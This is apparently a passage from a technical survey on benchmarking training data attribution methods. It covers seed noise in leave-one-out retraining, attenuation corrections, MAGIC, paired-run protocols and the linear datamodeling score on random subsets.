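| How would the existing model change if training continued without this example? | Warm-start retraining minus a control run | Number of extra steps, optimizer settings and batches |
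| How accurately does this method carry out the influence-function calculation? | PBRF | Trained parameters and damping |

Someone choosing data for a new model needs the first standard, while someone studying a downloaded model can usually apply only the second. If training is random, both require averaging over several seeds. Scores under the second standard should be reported with the number of extra training steps, preferably for several different numbers of steps, because the best estimator can change with that number. The third standard, the PBRF, suits developers of approximation methods. The difference between an estimate and the PBRF includes both linearization error and solver error. Computing the PBRF also requires an optimization, which has to run until its remaining error is small compared with the effects being measured.

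A small benchmark can include all three standards. For a network with 61 parameters and 200 training examples, each seed requires 602 runs: the original, a control, and 200 for each standard. Computing the correlation between the cold-start and warm-start effects is also useful. If it is low, no estimator can predict both well, and a poor score on one may reflect the choice of standard more than the quality of the estimator.

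## Random seeds and the noise in retrained ground truth

The random seed used to train a neural network mainly determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The same retraining procedure can give leave-one-out effects of different sizes or opposite signs with different seeds. A benchmark with one run per deletion may therefore give a low score to an estimator that predicts the average effect perfectly. Averaging over seeds reduces this problem. One can also calculate how many seeds a benchmark needs and correct the score for the remaining noise.

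### How much the effects change between seeds

Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard measured this variation in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images. They computed how removing each training image changed the loss on each of 200 test images, retraining from the same initial parameters as the full-data run. They repeated the experiment with other initial parameters and correlated the two sets of effects for each test image. The average Pearson correlation was 0.043, so the effects under one initialization barely predicted those under another.

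They also varied the batch size and the order of the training data, and ran the same tests on about 800 handwritten As and Bs from the CoMNIST dataset. In the table, the overlap is the share of the most influential tenth of training images that two runs had in common. Random choices would give an overlap of 10 percent.

| What differed between runs | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | MNIST, overlap | CoMNIST, Pearson |
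|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% | 0.008 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.046 | 17% | 0.004 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.116 | 27% | 0.014 |

These values are rough because each experiment used only four seeds, which give six pairs of runs. In another test, K and Søgaard changed the initial parameters and the data order together and compared 50 pairs of models. The average correlation on MNIST was 0.238, much higher than with either change alone, even though changing both should add noise.

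They then averaged the effects over 20 seeds and compared the result with the average over 20 other seeds. The correlation rose to 0.595 on MNIST but was only 0.007 on CoMNIST. Averaging therefore gave fairly consistent effects on MNIST. On CoMNIST, either 20 seeds were far too few or the average effects hardly differed between images.

Influence estimates also vary between seeds. On MNIST, influence functions computed with the exact inverse of the damped Hessian had a correlation of 0.023 between initializations, compared with 0.782 for gradient dot products. The higher correlation does not mean that dot products are more accurate, since arbitrary scores that never changed would have a correlation of 1. An estimator that perfectly predicted each seed's own effects would have a correlation of only 0.043.

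K and Søgaard give this instability as another reason to reject leave-one-out effects as a gold standard, and propose testing estimators on how well they find poisoned training images. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that one run per deletion measures the average effect poorly.

### Which effects exceed the noise

Nguyen and colleagues asked which individual effects are large enough to distinguish from this noise. They trained ten models on each of their small image sets, and ten more with each training image left out in turn. They kept the last five checkpoints from every run, which gave 50 values of each test image's loss with a training image and 50 without it. They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect for each pair of training and test images differed from zero.

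| Random choice | Average p-value, three-class MNIST | Average p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

These results are for a two-layer convolutional network. A vision transformer had average p-values of 0.786 and 0.777 with random batches. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often dominates the effects, that most of the noise comes from the initial parameters, and that a few pairs of images still have consistent effects.

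The p-values are doubtful because the test underestimates its standard error. The published formula computes the variance of all 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences between a loss without the image and a loss with it, then divides by 2,500. But these differences reuse the same 100 losses, so they are not independent. If the losses have standard deviation $s$, the variance of the differences is about $2s^2$. With 50 independent losses on each side, the average difference would have variance $2s^2/50$, so the formula's standard error would be about 7 times too small. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another. If they were identical, there would be only ten independent losses on each side, and the standard error would be about 16 times too small.

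This error makes too many effects look significant, but ignoring the pairing of the runs makes too few look significant. A run without an image shares its initial parameters or batches with a run that includes it, so the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and the formula overstates the noise in their difference.

Several of the reported average p-values are between 0.62 and 0.79, so the standard error was probably too large in those cases. If no image had any effect and the standard error were correct, the p-values would average about 0.5, and real effects would lower the average. With the published formula, the standard error could be too large only if the paired losses were almost perfectly correlated. Alternatively, the code may have used a different divisor.

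A safer test is to average the five checkpoints of each run, take the difference within each pair of runs, and apply an ordinary t-test to the ten differences. One should also compare the number of significant effects with the number expected by chance. With the 135,000 pairs of images in the MNIST experiment, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 6,750 false positives even if no image had any effect.

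Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating estimators on the pairs with little noise. However, choosing pairs by significance favours those with large effects, for which correlations tend to be higher, and includes some that passed the threshold by luck. Keeping all the pairs and correcting the score for noise avoids both problems.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Consider one query and a set of deletions. Let $T_i$ be the average effect of deletion $i$ over all possible seeds, and let $M_i$ be the average over $R$ runs. The measured value is $M_i=T_i+e_i$, where $e_i$ is the remaining noise. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects across deletions and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single run, then

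$$\operatorname{Var}(M)=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

Now let $G_i$ be an influence estimate that is unrelated to the noise. Its covariance with $M$ is the same as its covariance with $T$, because the noise contributes nothing on average. Only the variance in the denominator of the correlation grows. If $\rho$ is the correlation of the estimates with the true effects, their correlation with the measured effects is

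$$r_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ compares the noise in one run with the spread of the effects being ranked. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* traces this attenuation formula to Charles Spearman's work in 1904 and uses it to reduce the computation needed for tests on random subsets.

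The correlation between two single runs gives an estimate of $\lambda$. Both sets of effects contain noise, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

For the MNIST correlation of 0.043, $\lambda$ is $1/0.043-1$, or about 22. A perfect estimator of the average effect would have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{23.3}$, or about 0.21, with the effects from one run. Raising this maximum correlation to 0.9 would require averaging about 95 runs per deletion.

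| Correlation between two runs | $\lambda$ | Ceiling, 1 run | Ceiling, 10 runs | Ceiling, 50 runs | Runs for a ceiling of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.238 | 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 14 |
| 0.043 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 95 |
| 0.008 | 124 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 529 |

The middle two rows use the two MNIST results from K and Søgaard and give very different budgets for the same images, so a benchmark should estimate $\lambda$ from its own runs. A pilot with 20 deletions and five seeds gives a first estimate in 105 runs. A ceiling of 0.9 needs about $4.3\lambda$ runs per deletion.

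On MNIST, the formula overestimates the correlation between 20-seed averages. Given the single-run correlation of 0.238, it predicts that two averages over 20 runs should have a correlation of $1/(1+3.2/20)$, or 0.86, but the measured value was 0.595. A likely reason is that $\lambda$ differs between queries. Suppose two runs have a correlation of 0.37 for 65 percent of the queries and zero for the rest. The average correlation is then 0.24 for single runs and 0.60 for 20-run averages, close to both measured values. In that case, more seeds would hardly raise the second figure, because the remaining queries have no consistent ranking to find. Estimating $\lambda$ for each query is therefore better than calculating it from an average correlation.

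### Correcting the score

Multiplying the measured correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ estimates what the correlation would be without noise. With $\lambda = 22$ and $R = 10$ runs per deletion, a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.54.

Estimating $\lambda$ requires the effects from every seed, not just their averages. It also requires care when all the deletions share the same seeds. Suppose four deletions have these effects on a query's loss:

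| Deleted point | Seed A | Seed B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The effects for seed B are 10 higher on average, perhaps because its full-data model happened to have an unusually low loss. This shift is the same for every deletion, so it does not affect a correlation within the query. Counting it as noise would make the correction far too large.

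The solution is to subtract each seed's mean first. If $\Delta_{is}$ is the effect of deletion $i$ with seed $s$, and bars denote means, the noise variance for $m$ deletions is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{(m-1)(R-1)}\sum_{i,s}\left(\Delta_{is}-\bar\Delta_{i}-\bar\Delta_{s}+\bar\Delta\right)^2.$$

In the example, the estimated noise variance is 4/3, or 1.33. The four averages have a variance of 2.67. Each average uses two seeds, so noise contributes half of 1.33, or 0.67, to that variance. This leaves 2.0 for the true effects, so $\lambda$ is 1.33/2.0, or 0.67. A measured correlation of 0.50 then becomes $0.50\times\sqrt{1+0.67/2}$, or 0.58. Without subtracting the seed means, the estimated noise variance would be 51, and the estimated variance of the true effects would be negative.

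The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The estimates must not share noise with the measured effects. Computing them on models trained with different seeds ensures this. If both use the same few models, the estimates may partly match effects that are specific to those seeds, which inflates the corrected score.
- After subtracting the seed means, the noise must average zero and be independent between seeds. Its variance may differ between deletions, since the formula needs only the average variance.
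- The formula holds for Pearson correlation. For Spearman correlation it is only approximate, and leave-one-out effects often include extreme values that make the two behave differently. In the 50-pair MNIST test, the average Pearson correlation between runs was 0.238, but the average Spearman correlation was 0.050.
- The estimated variance of the true effects must be well above zero. When it is close to zero, the corrected correlation is unstable and may exceed 1, and more runs are the only remedy.

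A report of the corrected score should include the original score, the value of $\lambda$, and the number of seeds. The bootstrap for the corrected score's confidence interval should repeat the whole calculation, including the estimate of $\lambda$, for each resampled table.

This correction does not remove noise in the estimates, which also lowers the score. Averaging the estimates over several models helps. On random training subsets, Wang and colleagues found that averaging often raised an influence function's rank correlation from about 0.5 to 0.6.

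### Fixed-seed and expected effects

Whether the variation between seeds counts as noise depends on what one wants to predict. Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in training. The fixed-seed effect of removing example $i$ is

$$\Delta_i(\xi)=f(z_q,\hat\theta_{-i}(\xi))-f(z_q,\hat\theta(\xi)),$$

and the expected leave-one-out effect is its average over $\xi$. Suppose removing an example raises the query's loss by 1 with half of the seeds and lowers it by 1 with the other half. The expected effect is zero, although the removal changes every model.

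The fixed-seed effect matters to someone who wants to know how a particular model's training run would have ended without the example. When choosing data for a future run, the expected effect matters instead, because that run's random choices are still unknown.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call the fixed-seed problem single-model data attribution. They split the squared error of any prediction into two parts. The first is the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the outcome across seeds, which no method can reduce without knowing the seed. Fixing every random choice makes the second part zero, so a perfect score becomes possible.

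The fixed-seed effect also depends on what counts as the same seed after a deletion. The later examples can keep their places in the batches or move up by one, and the two choices may give very different models. The expected effect does not depend on how the runs are paired, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Pairing changes only the number of runs needed to measure the expected effect.

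### Predicting the fixed-seed effect

Unrolled differentiation suits the fixed-seed effect because it differentiates through the updates of one particular run. When the constant model from the previous section is trained for ten steps, setting the weight of the example with target 10 to zero while keeping the divisor at 5 changes the prediction by −1.19. Unrolled differentiation estimates this change as −1.09, closer than the influence function's −1.48. Its remaining error comes from extrapolating linearly to full removal.

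MAGIC calculates the same kind of derivative by working backwards through the run:

1. Train the model with fixed random choices, saving enough information to recover the state after every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step. Calculate how a small change in the weight of each example in that batch would have changed the query's loss, then work out the gradient with respect to the previous state.
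4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The result is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to each example's weight, and the negative of that derivative is the predicted effect of removing that example. The calculation covers the optimizer's full state, including Adam's running averages, and does not approximate the Hessian.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of examples. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they removed 1 percent of the images at a time and retrained with the same random choices. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well. Its accuracy fell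 as they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, as expected from a linear approximation.

These results are strong evidence that one can predict fixed-seed effects in neural networks. They do not test single deletions directly, since removing 1 percent of CIFAR-10 removes 500 images. The linear approximation should be better for one image, but the effect is much smaller, so numerical errors matter more. The comparison with the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, also reflects a difference in target as well as in accuracy. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, earlier methods can predict only average behaviour. Even a perfect prediction of the average could score at most $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$ in a fixed-seed test, and without knowing $\lambda$ one cannot tell how much of the gap between the methods this limit explains.

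MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. If doubling a small change in weight does not roughly double its effect, the derivative is a poor predictor of what happens when the example is removed. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then does not measure the influence of any data used in those steps.

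MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as long as training. With 200 training examples and 500 queries, it would take as long as at least 1,500 training runs, while computing every fixed-seed effect by retraining takes 201. So on a small benchmark, MAGIC is useful mainly for showing how well a linear prediction can do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead carry the derivatives forward during training. This needs one derivative for each removed example, however many queries there are, so it is more practical when a benchmark has few deletions and many queries.

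*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes by using each one to compute the effects on a weighted sum of queries. A few well-chosen sums, each followed by a forward pass, give approximate effects for every query. The paper offers two ways to choose the sums. MAGE minimizes total squared error, which gives more weight to queries with large effects, while SPELL treats all queries equally and aims for a high average correlation. Each did better than the alternatives on its own objective, for a ResNet-9 and a 92-million-parameter language model.

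### Predicting the expected effect

Averaging fixed-seed predictions over many seeds predicts the expected effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalize this idea and call it distributional training data attribution. They treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. To approximate a draw from the distribution without the example, they take a model trained on all the data and add the predicted change to its parameters.

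The expected leave-one-out effect is the shift in the mean of this distribution, but removing a point can also change the spread. In a one-dimensional regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point caused the largest shift in the mean prediction. Removing a different point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A benchmark that reports only average effects would rank the second point too low for someone who wants repeatable training.

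They also tested whether noise could explain poor leave-one-out scores. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on UCI Concrete, a regression dataset on the strength of concrete. Training took 580 steps in batches of 32, and they kept the number of steps the same after each deletion. For one query, they compared the predictions of unrolled differentiation with the results of actual retraining, choosing the seeds independently for the full-data and retrained models.

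Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The distributions of outputs were wide and almost identical for every deletion. When they compared the means of the predicted and actual distributions, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of them. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy."

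The experiment shows that an estimator can score near zero on single runs and still predict the average effects well. However, it covers only one query and uses unrolled differentiation, which follows training more closely than influence functions do. In a separate test on the same dataset, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training, which suggests that influence functions might also do well there. Noise may not explain every low score in earlier studies, since comparing estimates with the wrong procedure, such as a warm start without a control run, can also lower scores.

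### Pairing the runs

The Concrete experiment needed hundreds of seeds partly because its runs were independent. Giving the runs with and without an example the same random choices can greatly reduce this number. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the query's loss between seeds and $c$ is the correlation between paired losses, the average difference over $R$ seeds has variance

$$\frac{2s^2(1-c)}{R}.$$

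Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and the effect is 0.01. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005 takes 800 seeds if the runs are independent, but only 40 if $c$ is 0.95.

For a correlation within one query, sharing seeds among the deletion runs matters more than sharing them with the full-data run. If each deletion used different seeds, variation in the loss between seeds would distort the ranking. The full-data run, like the control run for a warm start, is needed only to measure the sign and size of the effects.

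A paired protocol has the following steps:

1. For each seed, save the initial parameters and a list of the examples in every batch, using permanent identifiers. Use both in all the runs with that seed.
2. Delete the example in place, without filling the gap from the next batch. Alternatively, give its loss a weight of zero. This keeps the batches the same size, but in a network with batch normalization, which rescales activations by their mean and spread in the batch, the example would still affect the others.
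3. Turn off dropout, which switches off random units during training, or save its random choices too. A shorter batch can otherwise shift the random numbers in every later step. The same applies to random cropping or flipping of images.
4. Use deterministic kernels, which are versions of the processor's basic routines that always add numbers in the same order. Other routines can round differently each time, and training can amplify these tiny differences.
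5. Train the full-data model twice with one seed and check that the parameters are identical. If they are not, the fixed-seed effect has no exact value.
6. Subtract the full-data result from each deletion's result within every seed, then average over seeds. Keep the individual effects for estimating $\lambda$.

The earlier retraining rules, such as fixing the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule, still apply. Giving the left-out example a weight of zero while keeping the original divisor matches the change that unrolled differentiation and MAGIC describe.

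Pairing cannot remove all the variation between seeds, because the response to a deletion can depend on the seed. K and Søgaard measured each effect using runs with the same initial parameters, yet the correlation of the effects between initializations was only 0.043.

### A paired test on GPT-2 small

The leave-one-out test by Li and colleagues is a good model for this protocol. It used 2,550 runs, which covered 50 deletions with 50 seeds each. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters, the order of the data in each pass and the division into batches. Li and colleagues also turned off dropout, used deterministic algorithms and disabled TF32, a reduced-precision format that speeds up matrix multiplication.

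The LoRIF paper compared two estimators based on compressed gradients, LoRIF and the earlier LoGRA. It averaged each estimator's influence scores over all 50 full-data models. For each query, it then correlated these averaged scores with the average measured effects across the 50 deletions.

| Estimator | Mean Spearman correlation over 487 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
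| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both estimators clearly predict something about the effect of removing a single sequence from a language model's training data. The difference between them is less certain than the intervals make it look, because the intervals account for the choice of queries but not of deletions or seeds. Resampling queries, deletions and seeds together, and computing the difference in scores each time, would show whether LoRIF's lead of 0.032 is reliable.

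LoRIF also started from projected gradients with four times as many dimensions as LoGRA's, and the two used different damping rules. The result therefore favours LoRIF with these settings, but does not show which part of the method is responsible.

Li and colleagues do not report $\lambda$, so it is also unclear how much noise remains after averaging over 50 seeds. If $\lambda$ were 22, as in the MNIST example, the ceiling would be 0.83 and LoRIF's corrected score would be about 0.48. For noise alone to reduce a perfect estimator's score to 0.397, $\lambda$ would have to be about 267, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.004 between single runs. That correlation is extremely low, but K and Søgaard found the same value on CoMNIST. These calculations are approximate because they treat Spearman scores as Pearson correlations.

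The existing runs could settle the question without more training. One would divide the 50 seeds into two groups of 25, average the effects within each group, and compute the correlation $h$ between the two averages for each query. Two averages over 50 seeds would then have a correlation of $2h/(1+h)$, and the ceiling for a perfect estimator is the square root of that. If $h$ were 0.5, for example, the ceiling would be 0.82, and most of the gap between 0.397 and a perfect score would come from the estimator.

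## Removing random subsets instead of single points

Removing one example from a large training set changes a neural network so little that differences between random seeds can hide the effect. Removing half of the examples changes it much more, while the variation between seeds stays roughly the same. Researchers therefore now typically retrain on random subsets and check whether an estimator's scores, summed over each subset, predict the model's outputs. This makes testing practical for larger models, but an estimator can predict the effects of subsets well and still be wrong about single deletions.

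### How much signal random subsets add

Suppose effects add up, so that example $i$ contributes a fixed amount $a_i$ to the query's output whenever it is in the training set. If one trains on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples, the variance of the output across subsets is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,n\,s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the contributions. This is the standard formula for a sum sampled without replacement. Deleting only example $i$ lowers the output by $a_i$, so the variance across single deletions is just $s^2$. The gain is largest for random halves, where it is $n/4$.

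With 1,000 examples, removing a random half of the data produces 250 times the signal variance of removing a single example. If the training noise is the same in both cases, a noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ of 1 for halves corresponds to 250 for single deletions. For a perfect estimator to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the measured outputs, each output would have to be averaged over about 5 runs for halves but more than 1,000 for single deletions. Removing 5 percent of the data produces about 48 times the signal variance of a single deletion, and removing 1 percent produces about 10 times.

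If effects are additive, a subset test also measures the same thing as a test on single deletions. Let $b_i$ be an estimator's scores. Over all halves of the training set, the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the outputs equals the Pearson correlation between $b_i$ and $a_i$ over single examples, because the factor $n/4$ cancels. When no single example dominates, the sums are close to normally distributed, and their rank correlation is close to their Pearson correlation. A rank correlation over subsets therefore depends heavily on the largest effects, unlike a rank correlation over single deletions.

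Neither assumption holds exactly. In a model that predicts the mean of its targets, each example has about twice as much effect when the model is trained on half the data, so the gain is about $n$ instead of $n/4$. Models trained on less data may also vary more between seeds, which would reduce the gain. A convex model has no training noise, so a convex benchmark does not need the extra signal. It needs subsets only if people will use the estimates to predict the effect of removing many examples.

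### The linear datamodeling score

The usual subset test grew out of datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples in its training subset. Its linear version gives each example a fixed contribution, and researchers fit these contributions to the outputs of many retrained models. In the 2023 paper on TRAK, Park and colleagues used an attribution method's scores as the contributions and measured how well the sums ranked the retrained models' outputs. The result is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, the steps are:

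1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all the same size, usually half.
2. Train on each subset with several seeds, and average the measured quantity on the query over the seeds.
3. Add up the estimator's scores for the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the averages across the $M$ subsets.

The final score is the average over queries. A leave-one-out estimate $\hat\Delta_i$ predicts the change from removing an example, but the sum covers the examples that stay, so each estimate enters the sum as $-\hat\Delta_i$. Without this sign change, an estimator with a perfect ranking would score −1.

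As an example, suppose an estimator gives six training examples these scores for a query's logit: A 5, B 3, C 2, D 0, E −1 and F −4. Six random halves give the following results, with rank 1 for the highest value:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Average logit after retraining | Rank of sum | Rank of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, F | 3 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 4 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
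| A, E, F | 0 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |
| B, D, F | −1 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| C, D, E | 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 14, so the Spearman correlation is $1-6\times14/(6\times35)$, or 0.60.

Adding 10 to every score would raise every sum by 30 and leave the result at 0.60. Because all the subsets have the same size, a constant error in the scores does not change the LDS, even if the error is large enough to make every harmful example look helpful.

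### Training noise in subset tests

Removing subsets reduces the noise problem but does not eliminate it. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Simon Vary, Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini and Roger Grosse measured the remaining noise by training 28,000 models on random halves of three datasets. They trained ResNet-9 from scratch on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, and fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the attenuation formula from the previous section to their median noise-to-signal ratios.

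| Data | Subsets | Seeds per subset | $\lambda$ | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 400 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The noise is probably higher on CIFAR-10 because each run started from new random parameters, whereas the language models started from the same pretrained ones. With the common choice of five seeds, a score of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.65 without noise.

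If the effects of single deletions were additive, these ratios would imply a $\lambda$ of about 43,000 for single deletions from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and about 450 for WikiText-2's 4,656 blocks of text. Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small for their leave-one-out test. If their ratio for halves were also 0.39, their 1,024 sequences would have a $\lambda$ of roughly 100 for single deletions. The ceiling with 50 seeds would then be 0.58, and LoRIF's score of 0.397 would be about 0.69 without noise. The two experiments differ in their data and in their use of dropout, so only a direct measurement could confirm these estimates.

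With a fixed number of training runs, $N$, one has to choose between more subsets and more seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues prove that with $R$ seeds per subset, the error of the uncorrected Pearson version of the score is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}}+\frac{\lambda}{R}.$$

The first term grows with $R$ because fewer subsets remain, while the second shrinks because averaging reduces noise. Even with the best choice of $R$, the bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

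Correcting the score for noise, as for single deletions, works better than averaging the noise away. With as few as two seeds per subset, the corrected score's error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds without correction. The WikiText-2 runs shared their seeds across subsets, so Vary and colleagues first subtracted each seed's mean, as one should for single deletions.

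Comparing a new result with published scores may require the uncorrected five-seed LDS instead. Researchers can reconstruct it from two seeds per subset by removing all the noise and then adding back the amount that five seeds would leave. Across the datasets and estimators, this method needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs than averaging five seeds to reach the same accuracy. Using two seeds instead of five accounts for a factor of 2.5, so where the savings were larger, the method also needed fewer subsets.

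The reconstruction uses Pearson correlation, $r$, and converts the result to Spearman correlation with the formula for normally distributed data, $\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$. In 220 combinations of dataset, estimator and number of models, the conversion was off by less than 0.006 on average over queries. The conversion works because a sum over thousands of examples is usually close to normal. It could be badly wrong for leave-one-out effects because they have extreme values.

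The correction is also limited when noise is high. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the measured variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. With two seeds, that is enough for halves of CIFAR-10, but at a $\lambda$ of 250 a full correction would have to multiply the correlation by 11.

Vary and colleagues also predict how much the LDS rises when one averages the influence estimates over more models. If $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of a single model's estimates, then going from $K$ models to $E$ models multiplies the correlation by about

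$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

Two models were usually enough to estimate $c$ and predict the score of a larger ensemble to within 0.008. TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five because its estimates were noisier. These predictions can show whether a large ensemble is worth training.

### The bias from using few subsets

With few subsets, a positive Spearman correlation is usually too low on average, even without training noise. To find a subset's rank, one compares it with all the others. When the formula multiplies the two ranks of a subset, some of the terms compare both its sum and its output with the same other subset. Those terms measure Kendall's $\tau$, which is usually smaller. If $\rho$ is the correlation over all possible subsets, the expected value with $M$ subsets is

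$$\frac{(M-2)\rho+3\tau}{M+1}.$$

For normally distributed data with a $\rho$ of 0.48, the average is 0.39 with four subsets and 0.47 with 50. In their study of hyperparameters, Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each score, so this bias probably had little effect on their results. Vary and colleagues remove it with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding derived in 1948:

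$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

In the six-subset example, 11 of the 15 pairs of subsets are in the right order, so $\hat\tau$ is 7/15. The corrected score is $(7\times0.60-3\times7/15)/4 = 0.70$, up from 0.60 before the correction.

Averaging over thousands of queries reduces random error but leaves this bias unchanged. In a test of TRAK on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries and outputs averaged over 40 seeds, Vary and colleagues found that the corrected score from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2 percent. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. They measured these errors against the score from all 300 subsets and drew the smaller samples from the same 300, so the errors do not include the uncertainty from choosing those 300. The correction makes only the average over queries accurate, and the score for a single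 query remains coarse because its Spearman correlation has only 11 possible values with four subsets.

### Accuracy on subsets and on single deletions

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of removing one example as the idealized goal of attribution, but they evaluate their influence-function solver with the LDS. This substitution works if an example's effect does not depend on which other examples are present. To describe how the effect can vary, Heidari and colleagues define $g_i(t)$ as the average effect of adding example $i$ to a random subset that includes each of the other examples with probability $t$. This is the leave-one-out effect with the opposite sign at $t=1$, and the average effect in subsets of about half the data at $t=1/2$. These two values are equal if effects are additive, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

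One of their experiments shows how misleading accuracy on subsets can be. The task had 24 groups of training data. Each query required two arithmetic relations, and a model could learn each relation from any of three interchangeable groups. They trained small transformers on subsets of the groups and fitted several datamodels to the results for 1,024 random subsets. They then tested the datamodels' predictions on 256 new random subsets and on the removal of single groups from the full data. The table gives the subset error as a share of the variance in the outcomes and the single-group error in units of log probability.

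| Datamodel | Error on random subsets | Error on single removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.918 | 0.556 |
| Linear | 0.669 | 1.184 |
| Sparse cubic polynomial | 0.271 | 3.136 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 0.559 |

The linear datamodel predicted the random subsets better than a model given only the number of groups present, but its error on single removals was twice as large. The polynomial did much better than the linear model on subsets but much worse on single removals. Removing one group leaves two others with the same relation, so the true effects should be small. A model fitted to random subsets, in which a relation is often missing, can easily overestimate these effects.

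These datamodels were fitted to retrained models, whereas influence functions use gradients, so influence functions may have a different pattern of errors. But the table clearly shows that good predictions for random subsets do not guarantee good ones for single deletions.

### Joint effects that a sum cannot represent

Heidari and colleagues also prove that adding up any fixed set of scores gives each example the same effect in every subset. This applies to influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and MAGIC, however accurately one computes them. Recomputing the scores for each subset would avoid this limitation, but the LDS uses the same scores for every subset.

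The simplest example has four groups of training data. The model answers a query correctly if its training subset includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. All four groups play the same role, so any fair method gives them equal scores, and every subset of two groups has the same total score. The model answers correctly when trained on four of these six subsets, but not on {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The LDS is undefined because the totals are all equal, even though the scores are correct as averages. A datamodel that predicts the result for each subset directly can rank all six correctly.

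Heidari and colleagues measured this loss in trained networks using a task with eight groups, few enough to train a transformer on all 256 subsets. Each query required three relations, and two groups taught each relation. They fitted datamodels to 128 of the outcomes and tested them on the remaining subsets that contained four groups. They compared each datamodel's direct predictions with sums of its Shapley values, which are each group's average effect over subsets of all sizes.

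| Datamodel | Rank correlation, direct prediction | Rank correlation, summed scores (LDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Quadratic | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Radial kernel | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Tensor train | 0.70 | 0.36 |

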